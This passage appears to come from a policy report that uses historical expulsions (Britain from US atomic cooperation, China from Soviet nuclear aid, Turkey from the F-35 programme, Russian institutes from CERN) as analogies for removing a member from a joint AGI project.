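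A powerful state's departure can still prompt others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years, including France, Belgium and Denmark, though the organisation survived. Such a series of departures is uncommon, and these countries may have left because they shared Britain's complaints, not because Britain had left.

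These findings come from states that chose to leave, so they apply only loosely to states removed by other members. For example, members that expel a state probably feel less pressure to reform than members whose partner has left in protest. Survival is also a low standard, because some organisations go on meeting for years after they have stopped achieving anything, and the study counts these as surviving.

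ECOWAS has some reason to worry about losing Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which were among its founders in 1975. But its 12 remaining members include Nigeria, by far the most populous country in the region.

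## Britain after the United States cut off atomic cooperation in 1946

The United States stopped sharing atomic information with Britain in 1946, after British scientists had spent about two years helping to build the first atomic bombs. The scientists took what they had learned home, so Britain's later work gives some idea of how far an expelled member of a joint AGI project might get with knowledge alone. Britain was neither authoritarian nor aggressive, however, and no organisation expelled it.

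### The wartime partnership

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a fairly small mass of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough for a bomb. A committee of scientists confirmed in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Within weeks Britain became the first state to decide to acquire one, as Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest.

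A year later the positions had reversed. The US Army had taken over the American work, which became the Manhattan Project, and Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset".

By late 1942 the Americans had less reason to share atomic secrets with Britain. That December James Conant, one of Roosevelt's chief science advisers, argued that the only reason to give an ally military secrets was to help win the current war. The British were not producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb, so teaching them to make it would not help. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, adds that Conant suspected them of thinking about prestige and profits after the war. For some months the two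 countries exchanged little beyond information on one method of enriching uranium and on the use of heavy water in reactors.

Churchill persuaded Roosevelt, and on 19 August 1943 they signed the *Quebec Agreement*. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

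The agreement treated science and engineering differently. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, quotes its provision for "full and effective interchange" of ideas between people working on the same area of research. For the design and operation of large plants, the two sides would make separate arrangements in each field. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used the clause on plants to withhold a good deal of information from the British.

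In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short note providing for "full collaboration" to continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt told nobody in his government. After he died the following April, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photograph of the note. Churchill explained in his covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, that a trusted officer had flown it out. The American copy turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone had thought "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the atomic project, was something naval.

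### How the partnership ended

In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Their governments soon disagreed about what it meant. Britain wanted American help with the reactors it was planning to make plutonium. The American negotiators replied that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which might upset the talks there on international control. They also disliked having plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

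Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime project to help the American one and was entitled to something in return. Truman answered that the agreement to cooperate covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping to build reactors.

Congress was meanwhile working on the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The original bill allowed some exchange of information with other countries. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the project's Montreal laboratory. Brown points out that the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information". Truman signed the Act on 1 August, and it took effect on 1 January 1947. The maximum penalty for passing on "restricted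 data" was death. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written themselves.

Congress passed the Act largely unaware of the promises to Britain. It did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Churchill told Parliament in 1954 that he had shown McMahon the agreement on 8 January 1952 (Hansard, 1954). According to an opinion article in the UK Defence Journal, McMahon apologised and said there would have been no Act if Congress had known of the Hyde Park note.

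That was kind but hard to believe. When members of Congress learned of the wartime terms, they objected, especially to Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, assured the congressional committee on atomic energy that all the "embarrassing political provisions" were gone. Still, secrecy kept Britain from arguing its case before the vote. Britain had relied on one president's word, and his successor did not consider himself bound by it.

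Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new supplies equally. Britain had no plants to use its half, so it accumulated about 3,200 tons while the American bomb programme was running short. In the modus vivendi of January 1948, Britain gave up its veto, most of its stockpile and its share of the Belgian Congo's ore for two years. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine technical areas. Lovett told the committee that the United States stood "to learn more than we give".

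### What British staff had seen

Compartmentalisation means dividing a secret project so that people learn only about the part they work on. Conant had doubted that it would work between allies, because the line between research and development was "nebulous" and the same people often did both, but Groves tried it anyway.

Nineteen British scientists eventually worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Fakley's *The British Mission* describes how they joined existing groups instead of forming their own, and six became heads of joint groups. Most worked on assembling the bomb and on implosion, in which explosives all around a plutonium core squeeze it until it detonates. They did not join the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy. They were also almost completely shut out of Hanford, the site in Washington State where reactors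 made the plutonium, though James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, visited once.

| Part of the work | What British staff had seen | What happened in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Nearly everything | The first bomb closely followed the American plutonium bomb |
| Plutonium reactors | Almost nothing at Hanford, but they designed reactors in Montreal | Two reactors started in 1950 and 1951 and produced less than planned |
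| Extracting and shaping plutonium | Kept out at Los Alamos, but they devised an extraction process in Montreal | The first piece of plutonium metal, in March 1952, was too impure to use |
| Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion | A good deal, until the autumn of 1944 | The plant produced no highly enriched uranium until 1954 |

Britain was strongest in bomb design, the area its scientists had seen most of. William Penney, who led the British design team, had worked on implosion at Los Alamos and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane. He and his former colleagues could start from a design they knew had worked. Documents would have been a poor substitute for this experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing a nuclear weapon depends on skills that people carry with them and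 cannot fully write down. They conclude that if a generation of designers retired without successors, later designers would partly have to reinvent the weapon.

Plutonium production gave the British more trouble, as one would expect if compartmentalisation had worked. They had filled some of the gap in their knowledge in Montreal, where a team tested its extraction process on a spent Hanford fuel rod. The team recovered 20 milligrams of plutonium, and British engineers then had to design a full-sized factory from that work. The British also miscalculated their reactors' output and had barely enough plutonium for the first test.

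Gaseous diffusion doesn't fit the pattern. In this process, engineers pump a uranium gas through a long series of membranes until it contains enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists had done much of the early research and had worked on the American version, yet their own diffusion plant was the last of the British plants to deliver. It was the most complicated to engineer, and the unit that supplied its gas had to be redesigned because it did not work properly. Knowing how a process worked was of limited use without the money and industry to carry it out, so compartmentalisation probably explains only part of the British delay.

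Groves's restrictions did much worse as a safeguard against spies. They kept Britain away from the reactors, but Klaus Fuchs, one of the 19 British scientists at Los Alamos, was authorised to see the design of the implosion bomb and gave details of it to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested an implosion bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain did.

### How long it took and what it cost

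In December 1945, eight months before the McMahon Act, Attlee's ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium. A small committee of ministers formally decided to build a bomb on 8 January 1947. Britain tested one off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, almost seven years after approving the reactor and five years and nine months after deciding to build the bomb. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years.

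Britain tried to build an atomic bomb for far less than the United States had spent. In late 1943 the Americans already expected to spend more than $1 billion. The British spent £44 million building nuclear weapons facilities between January 1946 and March 1953, which was less than $180 million even at the exchange rate before the pound's devaluation in 1949. The UK Defence Journal puts the whole project at about 11% of the budget of the Ministry of Supply, which equipped the armed forces, from 1946 to 1952.

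The article describes this as economically efficient, which it was by American standards, but Britain was nearly bankrupt. Factories were closing for lack of coal when ministers approved the bomb in early 1947. According to Brown, those ministers left the main economic ministers out of the meeting.

Nobody can say how much sooner Britain would have had a bomb with American help. Drawings of the Hanford reactors would have spared British engineers some errors, and the McMahon Act also stopped them from buying the American helium they had wanted as a coolant. But Britain would still have had to build every plant from scratch while short of money and materials, and it met its own target date of late 1952. The Americans did give some help under the modus vivendi. In 1948 the physicist Walter Zinn visited Britain and provided crucial information about how radiation affects the graphite in a reactor,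 so the British changed the layout of the blocks they were already machining.

Less than a month after the British test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms. Britain was behind again, and this time its scientists had little wartime experience to draw on. A few had worked on early ideas for fusion weapons at Los Alamos, but the Americans did not find a workable design until 1951.

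The British cabinet approved a hydrogen bomb in July 1954. The first test, on 15 May 1957, fell far short of its intended power. A new design succeeded on 8 November, three years and four months after the cabinet's decision, and Britain tested an improved version in April 1958. Britain was five years behind the Americans, but had worked without access to their designs. It did have people who had learned how to run such a project during the war and the years of work on its first bomb.

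### Why the Americans started sharing again

Britain's first atomic test did not persuade the Americans to restore cooperation, though Churchill had expected it to. One congressman said exchanging information with Britain would be "trading a horse for a rabbit".

Attitudes changed in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a bomb to an American city. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower proposing that the two countries pool their efforts, and Eisenhower agreed. Congress amended the Act in June 1958, and the two governments signed a defence agreement on 3 July.

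At a meeting that August, the Americans described nine of their weapon designs and the British seven. Fakley, a British defence official, writes that the two countries' work over the previous 11 years had been "remarkably similar". The amended Act reserved the fullest exchange for allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. Britain thus regained the partnership largely by developing its own weapons, which the 1946 Act had made harder.

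### Did exclusion slow Britain or make it more independent?

Exclusion almost certainly slowed Britain down, but some people in the British programme thought it had done them good. Leonard Owen, one of its engineers, called the McMahon Act "probably one of the best things that happened", because it forced the British to think for themselves.

The Act probably did not create the British bomb, since ministers approved the plutonium reactor before Congress passed it. British officials had earlier accepted the restrictions in the Quebec Agreement partly because they wanted information for a weapons programme after the war. Attlee and his foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, also had motives that did not depend on the Act. Attlee later explained that he could not be sure the United States would stay involved in Europe. Bevin disliked the way the American secretary of state talked to him and wanted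 a bomb with a "Union Jack on top of it".

The better argument is that exclusion made the programme harder to stop. After the Soviet test in 1949, the Americans offered to set aside some of their own bombs for Britain if it ended its programme. The British refused, but offered to stop production in return for a full exchange of information and American bombs in Britain under British control. Several senior American officials and senators opposed this, and the talks collapsed after Fuchs was arrested in February 1950. The British might have accepted a less than fully independent programme if the Americans had been willing to share more.

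Britain stayed an American ally throughout and hosted American bombers, so "rival" is too strong a word. But the bomb gave Britain a freedom that some Americans had hoped to deny it. Brown writes that British leaders wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to restrain the United States, whose talk of massive retaliation frightened them. In April 1954 Churchill told Parliament that Britain's own research had given it "an independent position" (Hansard).

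Britain lost some of that independence once cooperation resumed. In 1962 it agreed to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines. Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, argues that the restored relationship favoured the Americans and ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent. The UK Defence Journal disagrees because Britain still makes its own warheads and only its prime minister can order their use. On either view, the United States gained more influence over British weapons by supplying parts of them than by refusing to help.

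### The Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union's break with China is closer to removing a partner that others consider dangerous. In October 1957 the Soviet government promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make its own. Soviet engineers were also helping design and equip nuclear plants there, including a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou.

The two governments then fell out. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted better relations with the United States and was alarmed by Mao Zedong's apparent willingness to risk a nuclear war. In 1958 Chinese forces shelled islands held by the rival government in Taiwan, which the United States had promised to defend. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership told China that it would not send the bomb or the data, citing the test-ban talks in Geneva. In the summer of 1960 it withdrew all its specialists from China, about 1,400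 people in many industries, and many took their blueprints with them.

China tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, five years and four months after the Soviet letter, despite a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Chinese scientists named the project 596, after the year and month of the letter.

British scientists knew the bomb's design from working on it but had no plants, while China was left with plants that were partly built and equipped. Soviet designers had described a bomb only in outline, so the Chinese had to work out most of the design themselves. They completed the Lanzhou plant without Soviet help, and in January 1964 it produced uranium suitable for a bomb. Khrushchev had recalled his engineers but could not take back the buildings and machinery, which had saved China some of the slowest and most expensive work.

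The dates don't prove that plants are worth more than design knowledge. China's programme had started in 1955, so it had several years of Soviet help before the break. China was also willing to spend a great deal on it, and several of the programme's leading scientists had trained in the West.

Unlike Britain and the United States, the Soviet Union and China were not reunited by a shared enemy, and Khrushchev had lost any say he might have had over how China used its weapons. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first atomic test. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought each other on their border.

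## Turkey's removal from the F-35 fighter programme

Turkey was a partner for 17 years in the F-35 programme, an American-led project to develop and build a stealth fighter. In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme for buying an air defence system from Russia. Turkish factories were then making more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. Turkey had also paid for jets that were still in the United States, and it never received them.

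The American government removed Turkey on security grounds. It did not cite President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's treatment of his opponents, although critics already called him authoritarian. It also had to solve the problem of its reliance on Turkey as a supplier, which hardly arose when the Soviet Union abandoned China's bomb project.

### What the partners paid for

The American company Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 in October 2001, and the United States invited allies to share the cost. Britain had joined in January 2001, and seven more countries, including Turkey, followed in 2002. Partners did not have to buy the aircraft, as a Lockheed executive explained in testimony published by openparliament.ca. Turkey contributed $175 million, according to Avionews' *DOD, Turkey sign Joint Strike Fighter agreement*. In return for their contributions, partners got a place in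 the joint programme office and a chance for their companies to win work.

They had no guaranteed share of that work. The U.S. Air Force described a "best value" model, in which the programme chose suppliers on quality, price and timeliness. Under this model, ten Turkish companies had contracts worth more than $1 billion by 2019.

In late 2006, the partners began signing a second agreement, which covered production, maintenance and upgrades. The eight foreign partners said they intended to buy 710 aircraft in total, though Warwick pointed out at the time that signing did not commit them to an order. Turkey planned to buy 100.

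The partners helped run the programme through a steering board. The JSF Executive Steering Board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008), which changed the planned aircraft numbers in November 2008, listed all nine defence ministries, including Turkey's. But the US Department of Defense handled most of the contracts, under American law, and only the official in charge of a contract could instruct its contractors. Partners could therefore help decide how many aircraft the programme should plan for but could not order contractors to build them.

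The United States also limited what partners could learn. In 2006 several of them, led by Britain, threatened to leave because they feared it would withhold the stealth technology and electronics they needed to maintain and modify their jets, according to Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006). Britain signed the agreement that December after obtaining what its defence procurement minister, quoted by FlightGlobal, called the "necessary assurances". In 2009 an American official said that no partner, not even Britain, would receive the source code for the aircraft's software.

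Britain had contributed about $2 billion to development, more than ten times as much as Turkey. If Britain had to threaten to leave the programme to get enough information to maintain its own aircraft, Turkey is unlikely to have been given more information.

### The Russian missiles

Turkey agreed in 2017 to buy the S-400, a Russian system of mobile radars and long-range anti-aircraft missiles, for $2.5 billion. The United States had repeatedly offered its Patriot system instead.

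The United States objected that an S-400 battery in Turkey could collect data on how to detect the F-35. The aircraft's shape and coatings scatter or absorb most of the radar energy that hits them, but a very weak echo remains, which varies with the radar's frequency and viewing angle. The battery's operators could have tracked the same F-35s taking off and landing every day, when they already knew where the aircraft were, and gradually built up a record of what to look for. Janes' *USAF to take Turkish F-35s forfeited over Russian GBAD procurement* describes the further fear that the system's networked software would pass this information to Moscow. Every other country flying the F-35 would then have been more exposed.

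Turkey called the claim baseless. It said it would keep the S-400 separate from NATO's systems, and it proposed a working group with NATO to study the risk. Turkey said the United States never replied.

Outsiders can't be sure how great the danger was, because the relevant measurements are secret. It may have been smaller than American officials suggested. Russia already had S-400s in Syria, close to where Israel was flying its F-35s, and stealth aircraft often carry reflectors in peacetime that disguise their true radar echo. But years of daily observation at a home base would have been a much better opportunity to study the aircraft than occasional glimpses over Syria. With hundreds of F-35s already flying and many more on order, the United States had good reason not to take the risk.

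Washington had warned Turkey that it would be removed, but Turkey went ahead, perhaps expecting President Trump to protect it. Erdoğan had met Trump at a summit in Osaka less than three weeks before the removal, and the Turkish Foreign Ministry's protest afterwards appealed to "the understanding reached" there.

### How the United States removed Turkey

The first S-400 components arrived in Turkey on 12 July 2019. On 17 July the White House said that Turkey's involvement with the F-35 had become "impossible". Ellen Lord, the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons, set out the practical steps at a briefing the same day.

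Turkish pilots and mechanics training in the United States had to leave by 31 July, but they kept whatever they had already learned. FlightGlobal reported that Lord would not comment on whether they could give Russia useful information about the aircraft.

The aircraft were easier to deal with because they were still in the United States, although Turkey had formally accepted its first F-35 in Texas in June 2018. A senior programme official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, that no aircraft or other material that Turkey had paid for was being sent there. The US Air Force later took over the jets. On the day of the announcement, American officials were still discussing whether to reimburse Turkey.

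Lord also said that production would move out of Turkey by March 2020, a deadline the programme did not meet.

The legal steps took longer. Later in 2019 Congress prohibited the sale of F-35s to Turkey for as long as it kept the S-400s. In December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency. In April 2021 Turkey's state news agency reported that the other eight partners had replaced the 2006 agreement with one that left Turkey out.

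In *US notifies Turkey of its exclusion from new F-35 consortium agreement*, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not discuss the new agreement but told Karam that the United States was still "formally removing" Turkey. She also described Turkey as "suspended". Both terms are defensible, because the July 2019 measures worked like a suspension, with Turkey still a party to the old agreement, and the new agreement turned that into an expulsion.

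### Did the agreement allow it?

The 2006 agreement probably included no direct way to expel a partner. Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts* includes a section on contracts, apparently from that agreement. The section refers to a later one headed "Amendment, Withdrawal, Termination, Entry into Effect, and Duration". Withdrawal is a partner's own choice, and termination normally ends an agreement for everyone, so neither is the same as expelling one partner. The decision to write a new agreement also suggests that the partners had no expulsion clause they wanted to use.

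Turkey might have struggled to enforce the old arrangement anyway. The contracts section sets out what "Participants" "will" do. Britain and some other governments use those words rather than "parties" and "shall" when they don't regard an arrangement as legally binding.

The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) called the decision a "unilateral step" that had no legitimate justification and was unfair to a main partner. It appealed to the spirit of the alliance but identified no clause that the United States had broken. Turkey was right that the step was unilateral, since the United States announced it alone and 21 months passed before the reported new agreement.

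By then the other partners had little left to decide. Aaron Stein, an American analyst of Turkish politics, told Karam that they had "basically put in writing" that they would carry on without Turkey. Any of them could perhaps have held up the new agreement, but that would not have got Turkey any jets, because the United States ran the contracts, trained the pilots, held the aircraft and controlled exports of the technology. One ally could protect Hungary in the EU because the other members needed that ally's vote, but the American government could act against Turkey without a vote.

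### The cost of replacing a supplier

| | Cost or loss |
|---|---|
| United States and remaining partners | $500 million to $600 million in one-off engineering costs to move production |
| | About $1 billion more if they had stopped buying Turkish parts at the end of 2020 |
| Turkey | About $9 billion in future work |
| | 100 planned aircraft |
| | $1.4 billion invested before the removal, according to Erdoğan |

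Lord gave the $9 billion figure at the July 2019 briefing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. It is an estimate of lost sales over the life of the programme, so the lost profit would be much smaller. Karam puts the price of an F-35 at about $90 million, so 100 of them would also have cost Turkey about $9 billion. Had Turkey stayed, its companies might have sold roughly as much to the programme as its air force spent on the jets.

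Lockheed expected little disruption, but GAO was less confident in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020). It counted 1,005 Turkish parts in the airframe and engine, some of which had only one supplier. By December 2019 the programme had found a new source for every part, but about 15 of them (1.5%) were not yet being produced at the necessary rate, and one missing part can hold up an aircraft.

Lockheed's representatives told GAO that it would take more than a year to get the new suppliers ready. About a tenth of them had never worked on the F-35, and each had to pass tests to show that its parts matched the design. Meanwhile, the programme was trying to increase production from 141 aircraft in 2019 to 169 in 2022. An official also told GAO that the replacement parts might cost more.

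The programme's supply problems began before Turkey's removal, however. In the two years to July 2019, while Turkish companies were still delivering, the number of parts that reached Lockheed late rose from under 2,000 to more than 10,000. Monthly shortages grew from 875 to over 8,000 in the second of those years. GAO concluded that losing the Turkish suppliers was likely to make the problem worse, but its figures don't show by how much.

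The Pentagon continued to buy parts from Turkish companies after Turkey's removal from the programme. In May 2020 İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's procurement agency, called Turkey a "loyal partner" and said its companies were still producing and delivering parts, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkey's departure from F-35 program could worsen supply chain issues* (2020). That October Lord told senators that most Turkish parts would be out of the programme by the end of the year, but that some contracts would run until 2022. Ending all the contracts in December would have cost about $1 billion and slowed production.

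In a letter released by Senator Lankford's office, a group of senators complained to the defence secretary that Turkish manufacturers were still supplying key components despite a ban that Congress had passed. At Lord's hearing, Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked whether the purchases could help sensitive information reach Russia. Lord said the Pentagon had worked closely with Turkey to prevent that, but would give details only in a closed session (Sisk, 2020, *US to Keep Buying F-35 Parts From Turkey, Despite Purchase Ban*).

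The delay gave Turkey some extra income but little bargaining power. Turkey could have stopped deliveries, which would have hurt the programme for a year or two. But it would have lost the remaining sales and probably any chance of returning, and the programme was already preparing replacement suppliers. The United States could manage without Turkish parts because companies elsewhere knew how to make similar ones. If a member made an AI project's most advanced chips, there might be no other companies that could make similar ones.

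### What Turkey kept and what it never had

Turkish companies had made sections of the F-35's central fuselage, cockpit displays and engine parts. After Turkey's removal, they kept their machines, trained workers and experience of building to the aircraft's standards. The partners' agreement required governments to prohibit their contractors from using export-controlled information for other purposes, but this could not take away the engineers' ability to work to very fine tolerances.

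Turkish Aerospace Industries made fuselage sections for the F-35, and some of that experience probably helped it build Turkey's own fighter, the KAAN, which first flew in February 2024. Turkey had begun the project around 2010, long before its removal from the F-35 programme, just as Britain was already working on its own bomb when it was excluded. The removal gave Turkey a stronger reason to finish the KAAN.

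Turkey's KAAN fighter still depends on American engines for its prototypes, and in September 2025 the Turkish foreign minister complained that Congress was holding up the licences for more. It is not publicly known how well the aircraft avoids radar. In October 2025 Turkey ordered 20 Typhoons from Britain. The Typhoon is a European fighter without the F-35's stealth, and Britain was one of the partners that had reportedly signed the new F-35 agreement without Turkey.

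Turkey never had an F-35 on its territory and did not receive the source code. Its companies knew how to make particular parts, which is much less than knowing how to design the whole aircraft or how its software combines sensor data. Turkey has had to design its own fighter, whereas British scientists came home from Los Alamos knowing nearly the whole design of the atomic bomb.

### The possible return

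On 7 July 2026, at a NATO summit in Ankara, Trump said that the United States would lift its sanctions on Turkey and that he would consider selling it F-35s. *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets* (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026) reported growing interest in sending the S-400s to a third country. It was unclear whether Russia would accept this, because its arms contracts restrict what buyers can do with the weapons.

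Trump went further on 1 December. He told reporters that Turkey had "agreed to get rid of the 400" and that "we're going to get Turkey the F-35s". Turkey's defence ministry did not immediately comment, according to Holland and Pamuk (2026), in *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*. Much of what the two governments have promised or asked for has still to happen:

| Step | What officials have said | Position in early December 2026 |
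|---|---|---|
| Giving up the S-400s | Trump says Turkey has agreed | Neither government has announced a transfer or named the recipient |
| Lifting sanctions | Trump said in July that this would happen | On 30 November the two defence ministers were still discussing how to do it |
| Selling F-35s | Trump says Turkey will get them | American law forbids a sale while Turkey has the S-400s, and Congress could block one afterwards |
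| Rejoining the programme | Turkey wants this, and its original 100 jets on the original terms | American law forbids this too while Turkey has the S-400s |

Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, was more cautious than Trump. He said the president could decide on the jets once the S-400s had gone to another country, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye* (2026).

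Buying the aircraft would be much simpler for Turkey than becoming a partner again. Several countries, including Japan and Israel, have bought F-35s without being partners. To rejoin, Turkey would presumably need the consent of the eight remaining partners, and its companies would have to win back work that others have been doing for years.

Turkey has been discussing a transfer of its S-400 missiles to the United Arab Emirates since July, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Xinhua's *Trump pledges F-35 sales to Türkiye after Ankara gives up S-400 system* (2026). But Satam (2026) notes in *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* that the Emirates also want to buy the F-35. If they took the missiles and later received the aircraft, the United States would face the same problem with the Emirates that it had with Turkey.

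### Did exclusion change Turkey?

The removal protected the aircraft almost immediately. Turkey has never flown an F-35 near its S-400s, so Russia has learned nothing from that combination. But by the summer of 2026, seven years later, the removal had not made Turkey give up the missiles, even though Turkey had lost the jets and its work on the programme and had come under sanctions.

Politics explains much of the change since then. ABC News' *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026) reports that President Biden kept Erdoğan at a distance, while Trump appointed a close friend as ambassador to Turkey and talks to Erdoğan often. But Trump was also president and friendly with Erdoğan in 2019, so a good relationship can't be the whole explanation.

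Congress's ban was probably decisive, because it meant that even a sympathetic president had to ask Turkey to give up its S-400s. Without it, Trump might have offered Turkey the jets and let it keep the missiles, which members of both parties have opposed. Turkey may also find the missiles easier to give up now that it is building more of its own air defences. If it does give them up, it will have met the main American demand, but at a time when a friendly president was offering something in return.

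None of this has required Turkey to become more democratic. Talks about the jets continued after the authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival, in March 2025. In July 2026 Trump described Turkey as "much more loyal" than some other countries.

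## Russian institutes and CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its work with Russian institutes on 30 November 2024 by letting a five-year agreement expire. Russia had never been a member, so CERN's member states did not need a power to expel it. They also had less to protect than the F-35 partners, because CERN does no military work and publishes its results.

CERN's main machine is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre underground ring in which physicists smash protons together and record what comes out. When Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's 23 member states were Israel and 22 European countries. Delegates from the member states sit on CERN's governing Council. Around 17,000 researchers take part in its experiments, mostly working from their own universities and institutes.

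### Russia's status before the war

Soviet laboratories signed their first agreement with CERN in 1967. Russia became an observer in 1991, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*, and its officials could then attend Council sessions. The cooperation agreement mattered more in practice. The latest one took effect on 1 December 2019 and set the terms on which Russian institutes could join experiments, send staff and supply equipment.

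About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes were working with CERN in early 2022. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, said they were involved "essentially in everything that we are doing", according to AP's *European atom-smashers ponder response to Russia's invasion*. On NA64, an experiment searching for unknown particles, two-thirds of the staff were Russian.

The agreement renewed automatically for another five years unless one side gave written notice at least six months before it expired. CERN could therefore end it without showing that Russia had breached it, which would have been hard because the agreement covered physics and the invasion of Ukraine did not violate it. But the Council had to vote to stop the renewal, or Russia would stay until 2029.

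### From suspension to expiry

On 8 March 2022, 12 days after Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN (2022) suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with its institutes. On 25 March the Council endorsed a halt to exchanges of money, materials and personnel. It also stopped admitting new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes, but let those already at CERN continue.

On 16 June the CERN Council declared in *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) that it "intends to terminate" the agreement with Russia at its expiry date. It made the same declaration about Belarus because of that country's part in the invasion. The declarations did not bind the Council. Fabiola Gianotti, CERN's director-general, said they left "the door ajar" for cooperation if conditions allowed.

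On 15 December 2023, CERN made its final decision to end cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). It probably acted then because it had to give Belarus notice by 27 December or accept another five years of cooperation.

The Council let the two agreements expire. It also terminated the separate memoranda under which Russian and Belarusian institutes took part in individual experiments, according to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023).

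The vote was secret, but the Geneva Observer obtained the result. According to Swissinfo's *Removing Russia from CERN ‘helps Putin’, scientists fear*, 17 of the 23 members voted to end cooperation with Russia, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The Council's earlier decisions on Russia had required two-thirds of all members, or 16 votes. If the same rule applied here, the motion received one more vote than it needed.

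### Why CERN waited

Mnich told AP in March 2022 that CERN wanted to punish the Russian government without punishing its own colleagues. CERN also had reason to hesitate because the collider was about to restart after more than three years, and some of its detectors had Russian components that might have been hard to operate without the people who built them. Nobody knew how long the war would last. Ambrose, writing for the American Physical Society, also points to CERN's history as a place where Western and Soviet scientists kept talking.

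Teams used the almost 33 months between the first suspension and the end of the agreement to transfer Russian tasks and know-how to other institutes. Mnich had the impression that this had worked in most cases, but he said there might be "exceptions where science will suffer", according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

CERN also had to replace Russian money. Russia had been paying about 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, or 4.5% of the cost of running the LHC experiments. It had promised a further 40 million francs for a major upgrade of the collider, according to AFP's *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024). Mnich put the promised amount at 50 million. CERN said it would cover the gap and expected no delay.

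The upgrade is running late, but this may be largely unrelated to Russia's departure. In 2024 AFP reported that the improved collider would start in 2029. Миронов (2026) reports in *ЦЕРН сообщил о завершении научных работ на Большом адронном коллайдере* that CERN shut the machine down for the work only in June 2026 and that the rebuild should take four years. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) gives technical problems as the cause of delays to two of the upgraded detectors and does not mention Russia in that context.

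Because CERN waited, Russian institutes could use the collider for most of the first three years of the war. CERN could accept this because the institutes were not learning anything it needed to keep secret. If the United States had given Turkey 33 months' notice and delivered its F-35s in the meantime, that would have defeated the purpose of removing Turkey from the program.

### Cutting off institutes, not nationalities

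By September 2024 fewer than 500 scientists still worked with CERN through the Russian institutes it was about to cut off. The earlier figure of 1,000 included several hundred at an institute that CERN later exempted. About 15 Belarusian scientists had already lost their access in June.

The Council's rule was based on a scientist's employer, not nationality, so a Russian physicist at a German university could stay but a foreigner employed by a Moscow institute could not. About 90 of the affected scientists found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States and continued their work. CERN helped people who could not safely go home, some of whom had signed statements against the Russian government. It also gave priority to those it needed to run the accelerator and experiments.

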